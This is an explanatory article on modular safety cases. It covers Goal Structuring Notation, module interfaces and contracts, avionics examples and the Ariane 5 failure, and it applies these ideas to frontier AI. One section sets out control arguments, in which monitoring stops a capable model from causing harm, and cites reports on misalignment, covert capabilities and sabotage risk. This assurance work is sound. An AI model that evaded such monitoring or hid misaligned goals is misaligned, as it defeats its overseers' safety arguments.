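# Modular safety cases: linking separately argued modules with contracts, from avionics to frontier AI

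## Safety cases and the reasons for splitting them into modules

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor reads it before deciding whether to accept the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to other industries, including aerospace, car making, health care and high-rise buildings. Engineers are supposed to begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep it current until the system leaves service.

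A modular safety case consists of parts called modules. Each module has its own claims, argument, evidence and context, and a declared interface to the other modules. Much of the method comes from avionics (aircraft electronics), where engineers needed it because functions that had each run on a separate computer were moving onto shared ones. Developers of advanced AI, and the companies that buy from them, have recently run into a similar problem.

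Any safety case needs more than test results. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Tim Kelly (2001) lists four elements: the safety objectives, the evidence, the argument that connects the evidence to the objectives, and the context in which the argument holds. A folder of test reports supplies only the evidence, so its reader has to guess why each test matters and whether it applies to the system as installed.

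### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Safety arguments get long, and their structure is often hard to see in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents them as diagrams of shapes and arrows. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by engineers and academics in the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation. The notation has six core elements, shown in the table below with text from an invented argument about an electric garage door.

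| Element | Shape | What it holds | Garage-door example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | G1: The door is acceptably safe for use at a private house. G2: The door reverses before it injures anyone beneath it. G3: The door cannot fall if a spring breaks. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and the goals below it | S1: Argue that the design controls each identified hazard. |
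| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Sn1: Report of force tests on the closing edge. Sn2: Report of drop tests with a cut spring. |
| Context | Box with rounded sides | Definitions, scope and limits | C1: Drawings of the door and motor; one household uses it. C2: The hazard list. |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | A1: The hazard list includes every credible hazard. |
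| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a claim or an approach | J1: The buyer's safety rules accept arguments made hazard by hazard. |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its test report. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of" and run from G1 to C1, and from S1 to C2, A1 and J1. The overall argument is that the door is safe enough for a private house because the design deals with each hazard on the list, and tests show that it does. If nobody had yet tested the door with a broken spring, a hollow diamond under G3 would mark it as undeveloped.

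The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. A context or an assumption applies to the element it is attached to and the whole argument beneath it, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

If a school buys the same door, both test reports stay true, but C1 limits the whole argument to one household, so it doesn't cover several hundred children walking under the door each day. If the hazard list leaves out fingers caught between the folding panels, A1 is false, and G1 can fail even though G2 and G3 both hold. GSN puts A1 where a critic can find it, which is a large part of the notation's value, but it cannot make A1 true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

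### Shared computers and the configuration problem

Aircraft computing used to be federated, meaning that each system, such as navigation or engine control, ran on its own hardware. Physical separation contained faults, so engineers could analyse each system and argue for its safety separately. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), many functions share a common computing platform. Kelly, in *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, lists the attractions as lower development cost, easier maintenance and flexibility in where each function runs. A principal motive for this flexibility was to let engineers change the configuration during the aircraft's life, and potentially while the system was running.

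That freedom complicates certification, which traditionally dealt with one fixed system and one safety case written specially for it. Kelly calls arguing every possible configuration in advance "infeasibly expensive" for all but a small number of processors and functions. If each of 20 functions can run on any of 8 processors, there are 8²⁰ possible assignments, about a billion billion, or roughly 30 trillion if the processors are treated as interchangeable. Memory and timing limits would rule out many of those, but would still leave far more than anyone could write up or review.

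The alternative is to make the safety case only for the configuration in which the aircraft leaves the factory. This is affordable, but it defeats the purpose of paying for a platform that can be rearranged, because each rearrangement needs a completely new safety case.

Kelly proposes dividing the safety case into modules that correspond to the structure of the system, with interfaces that let engineers add, remove and replace parts of the argument. This should limit rework. If a team rewrites the fuel-gauging software, it only has to redo the fuel-gauging module, as long as the new module still supports the claims that other modules rely on. Engineers should also be able to extend a baseline case, for example by adding a module for a new weather-radar function while leaving most of the existing argument unchanged. Finally, they should be able to justify variants of the same platform, such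 as a patrol aircraft and a transport, by combining largely the same modules in different ways.

Kelly says only that all of this "may be possible". He limits the saving in rework to changes that the designers anticipated. He also says the engineers must justify leaving the other modules untouched, and that it isn't enough for nobody to have thought of a reason to reopen them.

Dividing a case also lets separate teams work on it at the same time, and often the work has to be split between organisations. Kelly points to Britain's railways, where the operators of stations, trains and track each submitted their own safety case, and each case inevitably made assumptions about the others. The same paper quotes a 1997 British defence standard that required a separate safety case for software, as part of the one for the whole system, while stating that "it is impossible to present safety arguments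 about software in isolation". Anyone writing a modular case likewise has to argue each module separately and account for how it depends on the rest of the system.

### What can go wrong when a case is divided

In a federated aircraft, functions were isolated from each other because they ran on separate hardware. On an IMA platform, two functions may share memory and a data bus, so a failure in one can spread to the other. Engineers may reason about the two separately only if another part of the safety case shows that the platform keeps them apart, through design features known as partitioning. A safety case therefore needs modules that cover the platform and the interactions between components, intended or not, as well as modules that correspond to components.

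Kelly writes that "Safety is not a 'sum of parts' property" and describes how dividing a safety case goes wrong in practice. Teams overlook interactions between their subsystems. Two teams each assume the other is handling a safety objective, so neither does. Or most of the effort goes into one part of the case, while a neglected part undermines everything that depends on it.

The garage door can illustrate two ways sound modules can combine into an unsound safety case. Suppose the motor's manufacturer supplies a module for G2, with tests on doors of up to 80 kilograms, and the installer writes a module for the spring and safety catch of a door that weighs 120. Each argument is sound, but together they don't establish whether this door reverses in time, because it lies outside the context of the manufacturer's tests. Someone who compared the two documents carefully would notice the mismatch.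 Now suppose the weights agree, but the manufacturer's obstacle sensor shares a processor with the installer's remote-control receiver. A burst of radio traffic delays the sensor's signal by half a second, and the door closes on someone. If neither document covers timing on the shared processor, comparing them will not reveal the fault.

Kelly sets two basic conditions for separately justified modules to justify a claim about the whole. The claims that one module supports must match the claims that another needs, and the evidence and context of all the modules must be consistent. Many of the tools of modular safety cases help to meet or check these conditions: "away goals", which refer from one module to a claim supported in another; assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component guarantees and under which assumptions; and DO-297, the guidance under which aviation authorities can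 accept parts of an IMA system before the whole aircraft. The 80-kilogram limit violates the condition on context. The delayed sensor can meet both conditions as written, so a modular case also needs an argument that its parts do not interfere with one another.

### The same problem in frontier AI

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A safety case for such a system usually concerns catastrophic harm, and its central argument tends to be one of a few types set out in *Safety Cases* (2024). An inability argument claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. A control argument can concede the capability and rely on safeguards and oversight. For example, a model might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had unrestricted internet access, but monitoring prevents it. *An alignment safety case sketch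 based on debate* (2025) defines an alignment argument as one that the system will not autonomously pursue courses of action that could lead to egregious harm, "despite being able to do so". The earlier literature calls this trustworthiness and adds another type, deference, in which other AI systems vouch for the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to begin with inability arguments and to lose that option as capabilities grew. That point seems close. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, judge that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

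In practice, developers combine the types. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that mitigations will probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Nobody yet treats such documents as equal to an aviation safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Still, pressure for safety cases is growing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of safety evidence before release among ten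 critical gaps in the British framework.

AI developers face a new form of Kelly's dilemma. One model can serve many purposes in many customers' products, each with its own instructions, tools and users, and the developer keeps changing the model. There are too many combinations to argue separately, and a case for one doesn't cover the rest. Even a single case takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from one model, Claude Opus 4, which took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. At that pace, a developer that replaced its model more than twice a year and started each case from scratch would never catch up.

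AI differs from avionics, mostly in ways that make modular safety cases harder to build. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas a supplier may update a language model without telling the businesses that depend on it. They also argue that a model's behaviour depends so heavily on prompts, retrieved documents and tools that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system. If that holds without qualification, a module about the model alone can contribute very little to the safety case.

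Feakins and colleagues object on related grounds to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", which would cover only the first stage of a model's training. They argue that the steps of development are interrelated and that the strength of a safety case lies in evaluating the system as a whole. This is surely right about modules that leave out their dependencies, and Kelly would agree. The objection has less force where the dependencies have been recorded and checked, but that requires someone to be able to find them. Avionics engineers know that applications on a shared platform disturb each other mainly through memory, processor time and communication. It is much less clear that anyone could write such a list for a language model and the tools around it.

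## Deciding where one module ends and the next begins

Where engineers divide a safety case affects how easily they can find and record the dependencies between its modules. Kelly describes two directions for dividing it. In vertical division, a claim in one argument becomes the objective of another. For example, the safety case for a whole aircraft system includes claims about its software, and the software team's module has to support those claims.

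In horizontal division, one argument supplies the context of another. In Kelly's example, the first claim is that engineers have identified all the hazards of a system, and the second is that they have sufficiently mitigated every hazard they identified. The first is not a subclaim of the second, but the second is worth little without it. The two can therefore go in separate modules, with the first as context for the second. In the garage-door argument, an obvious place for such a division is A1, the unsupported assumption that the hazard list includes every credible hazard. The installer could replace A1 with a reference to a module that explains who compiled the list, how they did it, and why they think it is complete.

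A large safety case usually has divisions of both kinds. The modules and the dependencies between them make up the safety case architecture. GSN has a separate diagram for this, the architecture view, in which each module is one box and one arrow can stand for many dependencies. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group allows two modules to support each other, as long as the combined argument isn't circular. Suppose a software module relies on a hardware module's claim that memory errors are rare, while the hardware module relies on the software module's claim that the cooling fan starts in time. That is acceptable if memory errors don't depend on temperature. If they do, the argument is circular because each claim depends on the other.

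### Criteria for a boundary

Kelly takes four criteria from software design. The best known is high cohesion and low coupling, which means a module should deal with closely related objectives and refer to other modules as little as possible. If the module on fuel gauging also contained the only evidence about the cockpit display, anyone revising the display argument would have to work through the fuel gauging module too.

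Boundaries should also follow the lines between teams and companies, so it is clear who is responsible for each claim. They should leave places where engineers can attach arguments for functions added later. Arguments that will probably change should be in separate modules from the rest. For example, an aircraft's owner is likely to add applications over the years, so the arguments about applications should be separate from those about the operating system.

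Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, who tried the method on a military aircraft's mission computer, also considered how much assurance each part of the system needed (*The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, 2007). Engineers can concentrate their effort on the functions that need the most rigorous evidence if those functions have their own modules.

These criteria often conflict. Dividing the safety case by hazard may be the most cohesive choice for someone who wants to understand an aircraft's safety, because it puts everything about, say, the accidental release of a weapon in one place. But systems from several companies may contribute to that hazard, so the division cuts across the contracts. Kelly points out that it would in effect require a joint project team for each hazard.

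Engineers can also divide a safety case by safety function, but they then have to decide where to argue about interactions between functions. If each function's module covers its own interactions, the module is easy to follow, but a change to one function may mean revising several modules. Putting all the interactions in a separate module makes the safety case easier to maintain but harder to understand, because the reader has to combine that module with the one for each function.

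Choosing the number of modules involves a similar compromise. Small modules confine a change to a small area, but each extra module adds interfaces and agreements to maintain. Fenn and colleagues also found that different predicted changes favoured different boundaries, and that the best structure for the safety case was not always the best one for the design. They recommend assessing both structures together and revising the boundaries more than once. The criteria are not weighted, so the final choice depends on engineering judgement.

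### Following the structure of the system

The simplest rule is to give the safety case the same structure as the system. Kelly makes this the main aim for IMA, "as far as is possible", with a module for each application, separate from the modules about processors and other shared infrastructure. Companies tend to divide the work by component anyway, so the module boundaries usually match the contracts. When engineers replace a component, they know which module to replace.

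The benefit depends on how the modules refer to each other. If an application's module relies on the claim that the platform keeps memory areas separate, a new supplier can separate them differently without affecting the application's argument. If the module relies on one vendor's mechanism, the application team has to revise its argument whenever the vendor changes.

Engineers who follow the system's structure can still divide a safety case in more than one way. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues compared two divisions for a stores management system, which controls the selection, release and jettison of an aircraft's missiles and fuel tanks. The first has a module for each of the software's three main parts, and each module also covers its part's interactions with the other two. The second moves the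 interactions into a fourth module. The researchers judged both cohesive but preferred the second because it left fewer dependencies. In the second, each part's module can rely on a single claim that the interactions are safe, instead of having to refer to matching claims in its neighbours.

The most obvious way to divide a computer system, into software and hardware, has a related weakness. Bates, Bate and McDermid, in *High Level Organization of Safety Arguments*, judged this division easy to understand and adequate for small changes. But they expected so many references between the two modules that the division would probably work poorly for large changes over a long life. They added a third module for arguments that depend on both sides, such as whether the compiler is trustworthy and whether the program behaves acceptably when it runs on the processor. A new processor should then affect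 the hardware module heavily, the third module slightly and the software module not at all, provided it creates no new hazards to which the software contributes. They based this prediction on a small worked example, and nobody had yet tested it on a system in service.

For IMA, a module for each component is not enough, because the components can be arranged in many ways. Kelly suggests two additions. The first is a blueprint that defines a class of permitted configurations, with a module to show that any configuration in the class is safe. The second is a "backplane" argument, made once for the shared infrastructure, that covers partitioning for every application.

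### Kelly's generic safety case for IMA

Kelly applied these ideas by reorganising C. H. Pygott's template argument for avionics. The result has 13 kinds of module. Engineers would ideally argue ten of them once, for all configurations, and the other three separately for each configuration.

| Module | Subject | When engineers argue it |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Safety of the platform in any permitted configuration | Once |
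| Configuration rules | Safety of the rules on how applications may be combined and arranged | Once |
| Hardware | Correct running of software on the processors | Once |
| Compilation | Correctness of the compilation process | Once |
| Resources | Sufficient and reliable access to time, memory and communications | Once |
| Non-interference | Freedom from unintended effects between applications | Once |
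| Interaction integrity | Reliability of the channels that applications use to communicate | Once |
| Fault management | Detecting faults and shutting out faulty parts | Once |
| Mode change | Moving applications between processors without losing their state | Once |
| Transients | Safety during start-up and shut-down | Once |
| Application (one module for each) | Safety of that application | For each configuration |
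| Application interaction | Intended and unintended interactions between the applications | For each configuration |
| Specific configuration | Safety of the actual set of applications on the platform | For each configuration |

The ten permanent modules are the infrastructure the other three rely on. To show that a particular configuration is safe, engineers combine the argument about each application with the argument that the configuration rules are safe. For unintended interactions, such as one application overwriting another's memory, they identify the possible forms of interference in that configuration and then refer to the general non-interference module.

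Intended interactions are harder to settle in advance, because they depend on which applications are present. Kelly separates arguments about the message from arguments about the channel. Suppose a fuel-gauging application sends a figure to a navigation application. If the figure is wrong, whether that is dangerous depends on those two applications, so the argument belongs in the application interaction module. The data bus might also corrupt a correct figure. An argument that the bus is reliable can serve any pair of applications, so engineers should only need to make it once. Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, keep this arrangement and add a module on whether engineers can predict reliably enough that the system will meet its timing requirements.

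"Once" is partly an aspiration. Kelly qualifies most of the ten with "ideally", and at least two need later additions. The hardware module is an abstract argument that needs another module to support it for each choice of hardware, and the transients module may need extra arguments about how particular applications start and stop. The architecture is also a template, so each project has to supply its own evidence.

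### Translating between two standards

Sometimes one module offers the kind of support another needs, but states it in terms of a different standard. In Kelly's example, the safety case for a British military system needs a claim that the system's software meets a given safety integrity level under Defence Standard 00-55. The supplier can show that the software meets a given development assurance level under DO-178B, the civil guidance for aircraft software. Both levels call for particular standards of development, but their underlying requirements differ.

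Kelly puts a third module between the two. Its author breaks the integrity level into the military standard's separate requirements on matters such as testing, coding standards and choice of programming language. On the civil side, software that meets the assurance level must have satisfied each requirement that DO-178B sets for that level. The author then has to show that these civil requirements together support the military ones.

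Putting the translation in its own module means that the claims in the other two don't have to be rewritten, and later projects might reuse the translation. Kelly's diagram shows civil requirements directly supporting military ones, but he admits this is a simplification because real translations would need longer chains of argument. If the military standard requires something that has no civil counterpart, the supplier has to produce more evidence, because reasoning alone can't show that the requirement is met.

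### Testing a division before using it

It is hard to tell in advance whether a safety case architecture will be easy to maintain, so Kelly adapts the Software Architecture Analysis Method, which software engineers use to compare designs. Engineers list the changes that could credibly happen during the system's life, then trace each one through the proposed architecture and mark every module they would have to revise. A change is local if it affects one module, non-local if it affects several, and architectural if it affects a large proportion of them. If unrelated changes affect the same module, that module may be covering too many different things.

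Kelly demonstrates the test on an architecture with four modules. The system module contains the overall safety claim and relies on the other three, which cover application A, application B and the interaction between them. The modules for A and B also rely on the interaction module, because each application is safe only if the other doesn't interact with it dangerously.

| Change | System module | A's module | B's module | Interaction module | Class |
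|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rewritten within its contract | Unaffected | Revise | Unaffected | Unaffected | Local |
| A interacts differently with B | Unaffected | Revise | Unaffected if its assurances still hold | Re-examine | Non-local |
| New memory management scheme | May need revision | May need revision | May need revision | Revise | Architectural |

Suppose A measures the fuel and B calculates how far the aircraft can fly. If programmers rewrite A but keep every guarantee in its contract with the other modules, only A's module needs revision. If the new version sends its figures ten times a second instead of once, the engineers also have to re-examine the interaction module. B's module can stay unchanged as long as the interaction module still supports the same assurances about A.

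A new memory management scheme, by contrast, may create new ways for any application to corrupt another's data, so the engineers have to revise the interaction module. The assurances that A's and B's modules rely on will probably change too, and even the system module's claim about interactions may need rewording. Kelly regards this as "perhaps to be expected" when such a basic service changes. The designers at least learn from the test which decisions would take a lot of work to reverse.

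A contract can also omit an important effect, as the two garage-door documents did with the shared processor. If the rewritten A takes more processor time and the contract covers only the messages between A and B, the change will appear to affect only A even though it also affects B.

Kelly also applies the test to the generic IMA safety case, which has 14 modules when there are two applications. Modifying one application affects only its own module and leaves the other 13 unchanged, as long as that module still offers the same interface. To add a third application, engineers write a new module and update those on application interaction and the specific configuration, leaving 12 unchanged. New hardware has wider effects, including on the hardware and interaction integrity modules and possibly compilation. These figures are counts of modules, not hours of work, and the interaction module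 could be among the largest.

The test also depends on choosing the right changes to consider. Fenn and colleagues listed requests from customers, crews and regulators; new uses of the aircraft; fault corrections; and the obsolescence of hardware and of the tools needed to maintain the software. There were far too many possible combinations, so they selected changes by likelihood, frequency, size, complexity and relevance to safety. They accept that a modular safety case may not be worth making if engineers expect no changes. A division that passes the test should make the safety case easy to update, but the case may still omit a serious hazard.

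### Behaviour of the whole system

An obvious objection to modular safety cases is that safety is not a sum of parts, as Kelly himself says. Bate and Kelly cite the accident researchers Charles Perrow and Nancy Leveson for the view that independent component failures pose relatively little of the risk in safety-critical systems. If so, a team could argue soundly for the safety of each component and still miss most of the risk.

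Kelly calls it a "misconception" that a modular safety case cannot deal with the behaviour of the whole system. Interactions and combined effects need their own modules, and dividing the reasoning into parts doesn't commit engineers to believing that the system behaves as a set of independent parts.

Pygott's template, which Kelly reproduces, describes the kind of behaviour these modules have to cover. When an IMA system starts up, a fast process may report a slower one as failed because the slower one hasn't begun to communicate. If this happens often, the system may use up much of its spare capacity before anything has actually failed. During shut-down, an application that feeds data to the engine manager might close early and leave the engine manager to run up out of control. In normal operation, two processes may each wait for the other and so do nothing. A team that studied one component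 at a time could overlook all three problems, because every component may be working as designed.

Kelly's reply shows that a modular safety case has a place for such problems, but not that engineers will find them. Bates and colleagues would give the interactions module the top claim that there are no hazardous interactions, and support it by arguing that the contracts governing them are correct, complete and valid. Completeness is the hardest of these to show. Twenty applications form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of two or more. Nobody can examine them all, so the argument has to rely on general properties of the platform and on rules that exclude most combinations.

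Someone also has to find the dependencies. Fenn and colleagues did this by manual analysis, which they considered adequate for the assurance their argument required, but they thought systems with higher risks would need a more formal method. Kelly concedes in a footnote that how far engineers can reason about components separately depends heavily on how much independence they can assure in the actual system. If they can assure very little, most of the argument ends up in the interactions module, and dividing the rest of the safety case saves hardly any work.

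## Writing a module's interface in Goal Structuring Notation

Once engineers have divided a safety case, the author of each module has to tell the others what they can rely on and what the module still needs from them. This information makes up the module's interface. Kelly lists seven items that belong in it:

1. Goals addressed: the claims that the module supports and offers to other modules.
2. Evidence presented: the test reports, analyses and other solutions that the argument uses.
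3. Context defined: the definitions, limits, assumptions and justifications in the argument.
4. Goals needing support: claims that some other module, not yet known, will have to support.
5. Away goals: claims that the argument relies on and that a named module supports.
6. Away evidence: evidence that a named module presents.
7. Away context: context that a named module defines.

Goals needing support are easy to confuse with away goals, which refer to a specific claim in another module. Suppose a software argument depends on the input sensors being reliable. Sensor reliability is a hardware matter, so the software author lists it as a goal needing support and leaves someone else to find a module that supports it. If the argument also depends on a hardware interlock, and the hardware module already contains a claim that the interlock works, the author can refer to that claim by name as an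 away goal.

### The symbols and when to use them

GSN has extra symbols for modular arguments. The definitions below come from SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

| Symbol | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Module | Rectangle with a small tab at the top left | A whole module, in the architecture view |
| Module reference | The same shape, inside another module's argument | The entire argument of the named module |
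| Away goal | Rectangle with a line across its lower half and the other module's name below the line | A claim that another module states and supports |
| Away solution | Half-circle on top of a rectangle with the other module's name | Evidence that another module presents |
| Away context | Context shape with the other module's name below | Context that another module defines |
| Away assumption, away justification | Half-oval marked A or J on top of a rectangle | An assumption or justification from another module, mostly for use in contracts |
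| Public indicator | Miniature module symbol at an element's top right | Permission for other modules to refer to the element |
| "To be supported by contract" | Small marker below a goal | Another module will support the goal, through a contract not yet named |
| Contract reference | Rectangle with tabs at the top left and bottom right | A named contract module that links the goal to its support |
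| Interface connector | Small square on a module's edge | The interface that a link uses, if the module has several |

An author whose goal needs outside support has to choose between several of these. An away goal is the most precise, and suits situations where the author knows both the module and the exact claim. Drawing one commits the author to asserting that the other claim supports the goal and that the contexts of the two claims are consistent.

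A module reference uses the whole of another module to support a goal. This is reasonable if someone wrote that module only for this purpose, but the reference doesn't show which of the module's claims matter to the goal.

If the source of support is unknown or likely to change, the contract marker is better because it names no module. Engineers can then switch suppliers without redrawing the argument, although each new supplier needs its own contract. A goal with this marker can't also have the hollow diamond that marks an undeveloped goal.

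Away goals can also serve as context. Suppose engineers estimate a component's reliability from the service record of a similar one. In a justification box, they can only assert that the two components are similar enough, whereas an away goal refers the reader to a module that argues it. Away context and away solutions let several modules share one hazard list or set of operating records, which avoids the risk of separate copies becoming inconsistent.

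### A worked example: System X

Kelly illustrates the interface with a module called TopLevelArg. Its main claim, SysAccSafe, is that System X is acceptably safe, and this claim is marked public. The strategy below it is to argue over each of the system's safety-related functions, which are identified in a context element. Each of the three functions, A, B and C, has a goal with the claim that the function is acceptably safe.

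Arguing function by function works only if the functions are independent, so the author links the strategy to the away goal "All functions are independent" with a hollow ("in context of") arrow. Another module, IndependenceArg, contains the argument for that goal.

Each function then gets its support in a different way. The goal for A points to a whole module, FnAArg. The goal for B is an away goal, which the module FnBArg supports. The goal for C has a hollow diamond, because nobody has argued for it yet. The completed interface looks like this:

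| Item | Entry in TopLevelArg | Module with the support |
|---|---|---|
| Goals addressed | SysAccSafe: System X is acceptably safe | TopLevelArg |
| Evidence presented | None | |
| Context defined | SRFunctions: the safety-related functions of System X | |
| Goals needing support | FnCSafe: Function C is acceptably safe | Not yet known |
| Away goals | FunctionsInd: All functions are independent | IndependenceArg |
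| | FnASafe: Function A is acceptably safe | FnAArg |
| | FnBSafe: Function B is acceptably safe | FnBArg |
| Away evidence | None | |
| Away context | None | |

The module doesn't need its own evidence, because it only organises claims that other modules support. But the table shows that SysAccSafe is conditional. TopLevelArg establishes nothing about System X as a whole until someone supplies an argument for function C.

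In the module view, now called the architecture view, the same argument becomes four boxes. Solid arrows run from TopLevelArg to FnAArg and FnBArg, and a hollow arrow runs to IndependenceArg. Independence is just as important despite its hollow arrow, because the strategy fails without it. Function C has no module, so it does not appear, and a manager who looked only at this diagram could easily think the safety case was complete.

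If the company later decides to buy function C from a supplier, the author can replace the diamond with the contract marker. TopLevelArg can then stay the same whichever supplier the company chooses.

### What version 3 changed

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists the revisions. Version 3 uses "architecture view" for the diagram of modules and "argument view" for the diagram inside a module, because the word "module" had too many uses. It adds symbols for away assumptions, away justifications and the architecture view. It also makes element identifiers compulsory, where they were previously optional. Modular arguments need them anyway, because authors refer to elements by identifier.

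Version 3 also added an explicit definition of the interface, and a module can now have several interfaces. A company might publish one to its hardware supplier and another to its software supplier, each with only the goals that concern that supplier.

The new definition groups Kelly's items differently and adds the module's name, description and configuration details. Kelly wants the interface to show all the evidence and context in the module, whereas Version 3 requires the context that is relevant to the goals in the interface and "in scope" for them, plus any evidence and context that the author has chosen to make public.

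This could matter for limits stated deep in an argument. Suppose the garage-door motor's manufacturer publishes the goal that the door reverses before it injures anyone. Three levels below that goal, the manufacturer attaches the note "tests used doors of up to 80 kilograms" to a claim about closing force. A careful author would consider the note relevant to the published goal and include it. Kelly's rule is safer here because an author who read "in scope" literally might leave the note out, since context in GSN applies downwards and the note sits below the goal.

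### Why the context has to show

Kelly describes his interface as a "grey box". A module's author can hide how they reach a claim, including some of the intermediate claims, but not the context or the evidence. Context must be visible because a limit on a minor subclaim also limits every claim that depends on it. Evidence must be visible because each safety analysis contains its own model of the system, and two models may contradict each other. For example, one analysis might treat two parts as independent while another module's system diagram shows them sharing a power supply.

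Kelly's example of what happens otherwise is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the official inquiry board. The rocket measured its movements with an inertial reference system practically the same as Ariane 4's, particularly in its software. One routine aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that the software would be the same on both rockets.

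The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers knew that seven variables might overflow in such conversions. They left three of them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

The reasoning held for Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, failed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

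Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected. But among so much documentation, the assumption behind that decision was, in the board's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The system's specification also omitted the restrictions on use that resulted from its implementation. Lions concludes that declaring these restrictions would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory, and that such declarations should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

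In a modular safety case, the missing entry would be a line of context such as "The horizontal velocity variable stays below 32,768 while the alignment routine runs, because the rocket follows Ariane 4's trajectory." That line would have been enough only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory, but the partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the system's requirements. Both sides of a boundary therefore have to declare their context. The inquiry also found other causes, including that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's flight data and that the specification required the processor to shut down after any software exception.

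Authors also cannot declare assumptions they have not noticed. According to the inquiry, nobody had fully understood what values the variable might take after lift-off. SCSC accepts that deciding what context to record is "extremely difficult for complex systems" and suggests checklists based on known errors, such as two teams using different units. It warns that some mismatches are subtler, such as evidence from a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the product's.

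### Wording claims at a boundary

A module is easier to combine with others if its boundary claims state ends and leave the means open, as Kelly advises. For example, the installer of a garage door should ask for a motor that "stops the door before it injures anyone beneath it", not one that "has an infrared sensor". A supplier could meet the first request with an infrared beam, a pressure-sensitive edge or a limit on the motor's force. The second request excludes the last two designs, and a motor that met it could still be dangerous if the sensor pointed the wrong way.

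Kelly also recommends that goals needing support state "what you will accept" and not "what you want". He borrows this distinction from the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which sets a limit between intolerable and tolerable risks and an objective between tolerable and negligible ones. For example, an aircraft team might accept a seriously wrong fuel reading once in 100,000 flying hours but prefer one in 10 million. If its goal states the second figure, a supplier who can show one in a million fails to support it, even though the gauge is ten times better than it needs to be. Kelly suggests giving both figures where possible, so that the supplier knows the minimum but still has a reason to exceed it.

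Finally, authors should avoid narrowing the context more than the argument requires. In Kelly's example, one module's argument holds for operating temperatures of 10–20°C and another's for 20–30°C. Each may be sound, but both hold only at exactly 20°C, which is no use for real equipment. If the first team had tested up to 30°C, the two modules would fit together from 20 to 30°C. Kelly compares this to a mains adaptor. An adaptor qualified for 110–250 volts works with both common mains supplies, while one qualified for a narrower range may work with only one.

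A wider context needs more evidence, so the team has to decide how much extra testing is worth doing. Widening the stated range without that evidence makes the module easier to combine with others but makes its claim unsound. This is worse than stating too narrow a range, which people can notice when they compare the interfaces.

### How many goals to make public

A module's author can make goals public at any level of the argument, not just the top, and has to decide how many to offer.

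SCSC notes that whoever writes the overall safety case may want as many public elements as possible, to be able to refer to whatever the argument turns out to need, while a supplier may prefer to publish few, to protect its intellectual property. Fewer public goals also make a module easier to understand from outside and easier to change. If an author makes 40 claims public and other teams refer to 25 of them, revising those 25 may affect all of those teams. With three public claims, the author can reorganise everything beneath them. But if the three are too broad, other teams may have to ask for more, or repeat work already in the module.

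At one extreme, the GSN tool gsn2x makes every element public, as described in its *Modular extension*. This is convenient for a small team that owns the whole safety case, but suits separate companies less well. As a compromise, authors can share the full argument "for information only" and let others refer only to a selected interface. The customer's reviewers can then examine the reasoning without the customer's safety case depending on its details.

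Version 3 requires the author to include the related context for every goal in the interface, however short the interface is. A supplier can therefore keep its argument secret, but it must disclose the conditions on any claim it offers.

If an author changes a public goal's scope or context, SCSC suggests considering a new identifier, so that nobody mistakes the new claim for the old one. It also warns against having every module cite a numbered issue of the modules that support it. One revision would then force new issues of all the documents linked to it, which defeats much of the purpose of dividing the safety case. A single index of the current versions avoids this. Adelard's *Modular GSN Extension* describes a tool that scans the modules for actual dependencies, so that engineers can compare these with the ones they planned.

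### Checking the structure formally

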